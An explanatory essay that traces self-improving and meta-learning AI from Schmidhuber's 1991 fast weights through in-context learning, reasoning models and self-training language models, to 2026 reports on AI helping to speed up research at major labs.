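In 1991 Schmidhuber described a "slow" network that programs the weights of a "fast" one while both are running. (His self-referential weight matrix later combined the two roles in one network.) At each step, the slow network produces two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the fast weights W change:

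W_new = W + v ⊗ k

To look something up, the network multiplies W by a query q, which gives the answer y = Wq.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to draw on earlier text. Each word or part of a word has a key and a value, and the current one also has a query. Linear attention, a simplified version, adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query:

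y = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂ + …

If W starts at zero, the attention and fast-weight formulas always give the same answer. Suppose the network stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). With the query (0, 1), attention gives 0 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 7. The fast weights are (5, 7), and multiplying them by the query also gives 7. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out this equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*.

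The equivalence is exact only for linear attention without a normalizing step. Standard transformers weight each value by e^(k·q), divided by the sum of these exponentials over all keys, and no fixed-size matrix can reproduce this for texts of arbitrary length. Transformers developed from attention mechanisms for machine translation, so their inventors reached a related formula in a different way.

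The 2021 paper also introduced DeltaNet, which corrects the value stored under a key instead of just adding to it. Two Chinese language models from 2025, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, use refined versions of DeltaNet in about three-quarters of their layers.

### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber has argued for years that well-known researchers republished ideas from his group without citing them, and he presents the 1991 network as an early form of the transformer. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, told The New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he didn't deserve.

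Schmidhuber is right about the formula, and the 1991 paper deserves a citation wherever linear attention comes up. But the formula is only part of the transformer, whose success also depended on the stronger standard form of attention, on training that processes a whole text in parallel, and on far more data and computing power. Schmidhuber contributed a network that learned to program fast weights, but fast weights themselves weren't entirely new in 1991. Christoph von der Malsburg had proposed rapidly changing connections in 1981, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut had used fast weights in 1987.

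### Learning inside a fixed network

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Hochreiter's network learned quadratic functions in the same way in 2001. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made in-context learning famous with GPT-3. The paper cites Hochreiter's work and describes its own approach as similar.

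Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a fixed network could contain a learning algorithm. Suppose the prompt gives two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks about 3. An ordinary learner could fit y = wx, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

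so the prediction for 3 is 6. Linear attention can use the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and 3 as the query:

0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 6

The calculation is the same, except that attention never stores w. The researchers found that small transformers trained on problems of this kind behaved much like gradient descent. This doesn't establish that large language models learn the same way from ordinary text, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found clear differences between the two in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*

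### Pretraining as a search bias

Solomonoff wanted a system to find shorter descriptions of its past solutions and use them to decide which programs to try first. Pretraining does something similar by training a language model to predict huge amounts of text. A good code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a word to which the model assigns probability p, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it better. The training objective is mathematically equivalent to Solomonoff's, but modern pretraining came from statistical language modeling rather than from his work.

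A language model can make a search far more likely to find a correct program. Suppose the program is 200 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. If all 50,000 possible tokens are equally likely, the chance of generating the program is about 1 in 10⁹⁴⁰. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the chance is about 1 in 1.4 billion, and at 99% it is about 1 in 7. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small models, whereas AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands from better ones. The better models don't account for all of this reduction, because AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain more information.

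OOPS built its bias from problems it had solved itself, while a pretrained model gets its bias from what people have written. Pretraining removes most of the difficulty of finding the first improvement, which universal search had failed to overcome. But it offers no guarantee like Levin's, and a model may assign almost no probability to a correct but unusual program.

### Learning how long to think

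Under Russell and Wefald's rule, a program continues computing only while the expected benefit outweighs the harm from delay. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they learn from rewards which steps are useful. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model from January 2025, received rewards mainly for correct final answers. During training, its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

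This resembles metareasoning, but the model doesn't explicitly estimate the value of another step. A reward for correctness alone also doesn't penalize the time a model takes. In 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues reported in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that an early reasoning model had worked through 13 solutions to 2+3. Developers can subtract a penalty for each token from the reward, which brings training closer to Russell and Wefald's formula.

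People also often set how much a model reasons. In tests by Iacob and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 76.8% of new software tasks at medium reasoning effort and 83.0% at high. With the scaffold from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, it solved 85.7% at both settings.

### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write material for its own further training. It read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, and updated its weights on the passage and the notes. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. The researchers kept the notes that led to better answers and trained the model to write more like them:

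| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own first notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes after two rounds of training | 47.0% |

The model had only 7 billion weights, yet its notes became about as useful as those of a much larger model. It had improved how it learned from new text, but it would fail Pu and colleagues' test for recursion because the procedure for selecting notes never changed. The design resembles Schmidhuber's self-modifying learners, but unlike them, it keeps no record of old weights to restore. As the model learned from more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

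Later systems also generate their own problems. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model wrote mathematics problems that another copy could solve about half the time, and the solver trained on its most common answer to each. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-weight model rose by 6.5 points. But as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, which is a serious weakness in a system that evaluates its own answers.

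An outside evaluator avoids that weakness. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a search like AlphaEvolve's that also trained the language model on its results as it ran. It improved AlphaEvolve's bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876 (lower is better). However, the model learned about one problem at a time. Demis Hassabis told Axios that Google was still exploring whether models could keep learning in general use after training (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026).

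### Machines that help design machines

AI systems now help build their successors, as Good predicted, though he gave no design for such systems. AlphaEvolve made an important matrix routine used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini to generate proposals, so it sped up the training of the model it relies on. But this reduced Gemini's total training time by only about 1%, because the routine was a small part of the work.

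Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the lab. AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

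In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Ten days earlier, he had said that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, but that a full self-improvement cycle without people was still far off (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*).

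Both statements can be true. If AI makes researchers 20% more productive in a year when each further gain takes 20% more work, progress continues at the same pace, whereas without AI it would have slowed. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three more Gemini 4 models had come out. The October finding is stronger evidence because it is based on measurements, while Google has not disclosed how much of the recent gain came from automated research.

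Other labs may be further along. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Readers can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

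### What has not carried over

GPS, Eurisko, FOL and 3-Lisp all relied on descriptions of themselves that people had written. Language models have no comparable description of how their weights produce an answer. An agent can still read its scaffold, which is ordinary code, so the early approach survives for the part of the system that people wrote.

Working systems also no longer rely on proofs of their own utility, though some use proofs for narrower questions, such as whether code is correct.

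None of these systems rewrites all of itself. Darzi and colleagues let an agent edit its prompt and the loop that writes, tests and retries a solution, but not the language model. Zweiger and colleagues changed a model's weights but not the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's level of recursive self-improvement. A whole laboratory can change almost every part between generations, including the chips, the training code and the tests, but people and many separate programs share the work.
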